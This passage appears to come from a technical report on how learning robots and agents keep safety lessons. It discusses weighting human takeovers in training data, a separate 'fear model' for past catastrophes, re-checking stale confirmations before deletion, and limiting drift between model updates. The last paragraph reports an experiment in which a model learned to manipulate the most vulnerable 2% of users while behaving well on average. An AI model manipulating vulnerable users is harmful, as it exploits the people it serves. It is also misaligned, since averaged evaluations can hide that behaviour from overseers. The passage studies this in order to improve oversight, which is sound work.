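The target share is 50% for takeovers and zero for actions just before a takeover, while demonstrations keep their actual share. Ordinary robot actions make up the rest.

| Type of data | Example of actual share | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot actions | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 5% | 50% | 10 |
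| Actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |

Sirius outperformed the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and by 27% on two real-robot tasks. The share of time under human control also fell over three rounds of deployment. Sirius worked best when the target share of human takeovers in the training data was 50%. With a smaller share, the robot made too little use of the takeovers, and with a larger share, its training data became too uniform.

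Liu and colleagues also tested which runs to discard when storage is limited. In two simulated tasks, they kept 500 runs per task, out of more than 3,000 in one and more than 1,600 in the other. Discarding the runs with the fewest takeovers matched or beat keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding the oldest, the newest or randomly chosen runs worked less well. Runs that needed more help are apparently more useful for training, regardless of their age.

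This is good evidence for keeping corrections when the aim is to learn a skill, but the selected data would distort a risk estimate. Suppose 60 of 3,000 runs involved a dangerous situation, a rate of 2%. If the robot keeps only 500 runs, including all 60 dangerous ones, the rate in its memory is 12%. It should keep a separate count of what happened in every run, including those it discards.

The weights also make each correction more influential as corrections become rarer. If takeovers fall to 0.5% of the data, their weight rises to 100, and a single careless takeover could have a large effect. Each task had only one human operator, who had to watch constantly, so the experiments can't show how Sirius would perform under months of occasional and inconsistent supervision. The newer fleet systems use more robots, but their reported success rates don't measure whether the robots retain rare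 safety lessons.

### Keeping a separate model of danger

Another way to protect old lessons is to store them in a model that ordinary training doesn't change. Lipton and colleagues add a "fear model" to a reinforcement-learning agent. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the system saves the states that led up to it in a permanent danger memory. The fear model learns to distinguish these from safe states, with half of every training batch coming from each group. The agent's value estimate then moves towards

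reward + value of the best next action − λ × fear of the next state

where fear is a number between 0 and 1 and λ sets the size of the penalty. Even if the agent has stayed away from a danger for a million steps, the fear model keeps training on it.

The fear score isn't the real probability of a catastrophe, because half of the model's training examples are dangerous. If only one state in 1,000 is actually dangerous, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.1%. A designer would have to correct for this to use the score as a risk estimate.

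Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time near danger, an agent with an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward. With λ = 2 and ε = 1%, the limit is 0.02. But for a kitchen robot that needs to work near knives 30% of the time, the limit with the same λ is 0.6, which is too high to be very useful.

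In two simple test problems, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the video game Asteroids, they scored more points and had fewer catastrophes. The agent has to experience real catastrophes to fill its danger memory, which is acceptable in a game. In a workshop, human interventions could supply the examples instead.

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker learned from human interventions but couldn't learn new dangers after its training ended. A reasonable compromise would be to update the danger model separately from the agent, using only examples that a person has checked. Developers could then test each new version on all past corrections before it replaces the old one.

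### Scheduling re-checks

A protected model still becomes outdated when the world changes. Suppose an agent has confirmed that a folder contains only temporary files, and there is a 0.5% chance each week that someone starts keeping real work there. After three weeks, the probability that the folder contains real work is about 1.5%. After four, it is about 1.99%, slightly above the threshold of 1/51 (about 1.96%), so the agent should check again before deleting anything. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 50, the threshold would be about 0.2%, and the confirmation would be out of date within the first week.

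The agent should also re-check prohibitions, since its own experience will not correct them. Suppose it expects to find 100 more folders of a kind the owner once refused to delete. If there is a 30% chance that she no longer objects and that the folders are all disposable, asking her once could gain an average of 30, at 1 per folder, compared with a loss of 0.2 from the interruption. The agent could ask about several old rules together in an occasional review to avoid adding to approval fatigue.

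The weak point is the assumed rate of change. An agent can estimate it from how often earlier re-checks found a change, but a sudden change, such as a new colleague starting to use the disk, should trigger a check immediately.

### Limiting how far updates can move the agent

Developers can also limit how much each round of training changes an agent's behaviour. Jin and colleagues compare the model with a frozen copy of the original during training. One of their methods includes an explicit penalty that grows as the model's answers become less probable under the frozen copy. This makes it harder for a few unusual pieces of feedback to change the model completely.

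Comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a gradual rise in unsafe actions. Suppose developers accept any update that raises the rate of unsafe actions by less than half a percentage point over the previous version. Fifty updates that each add 0.2 points would all pass, and together they would add 10 points. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the drift, but a strict limit on how much the agent can differ from it would eventually prevent the agent from learning useful things too.

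A serious change may also not show up in an average. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model behaved appropriately with most users even when it had learned to manipulate the most vulnerable 2%. Developers therefore need to compare versions separately for different groups of users and for rare, high-stakes situations. For a coding agent, those situations would include every kind of deletion that anyone has had to stop.
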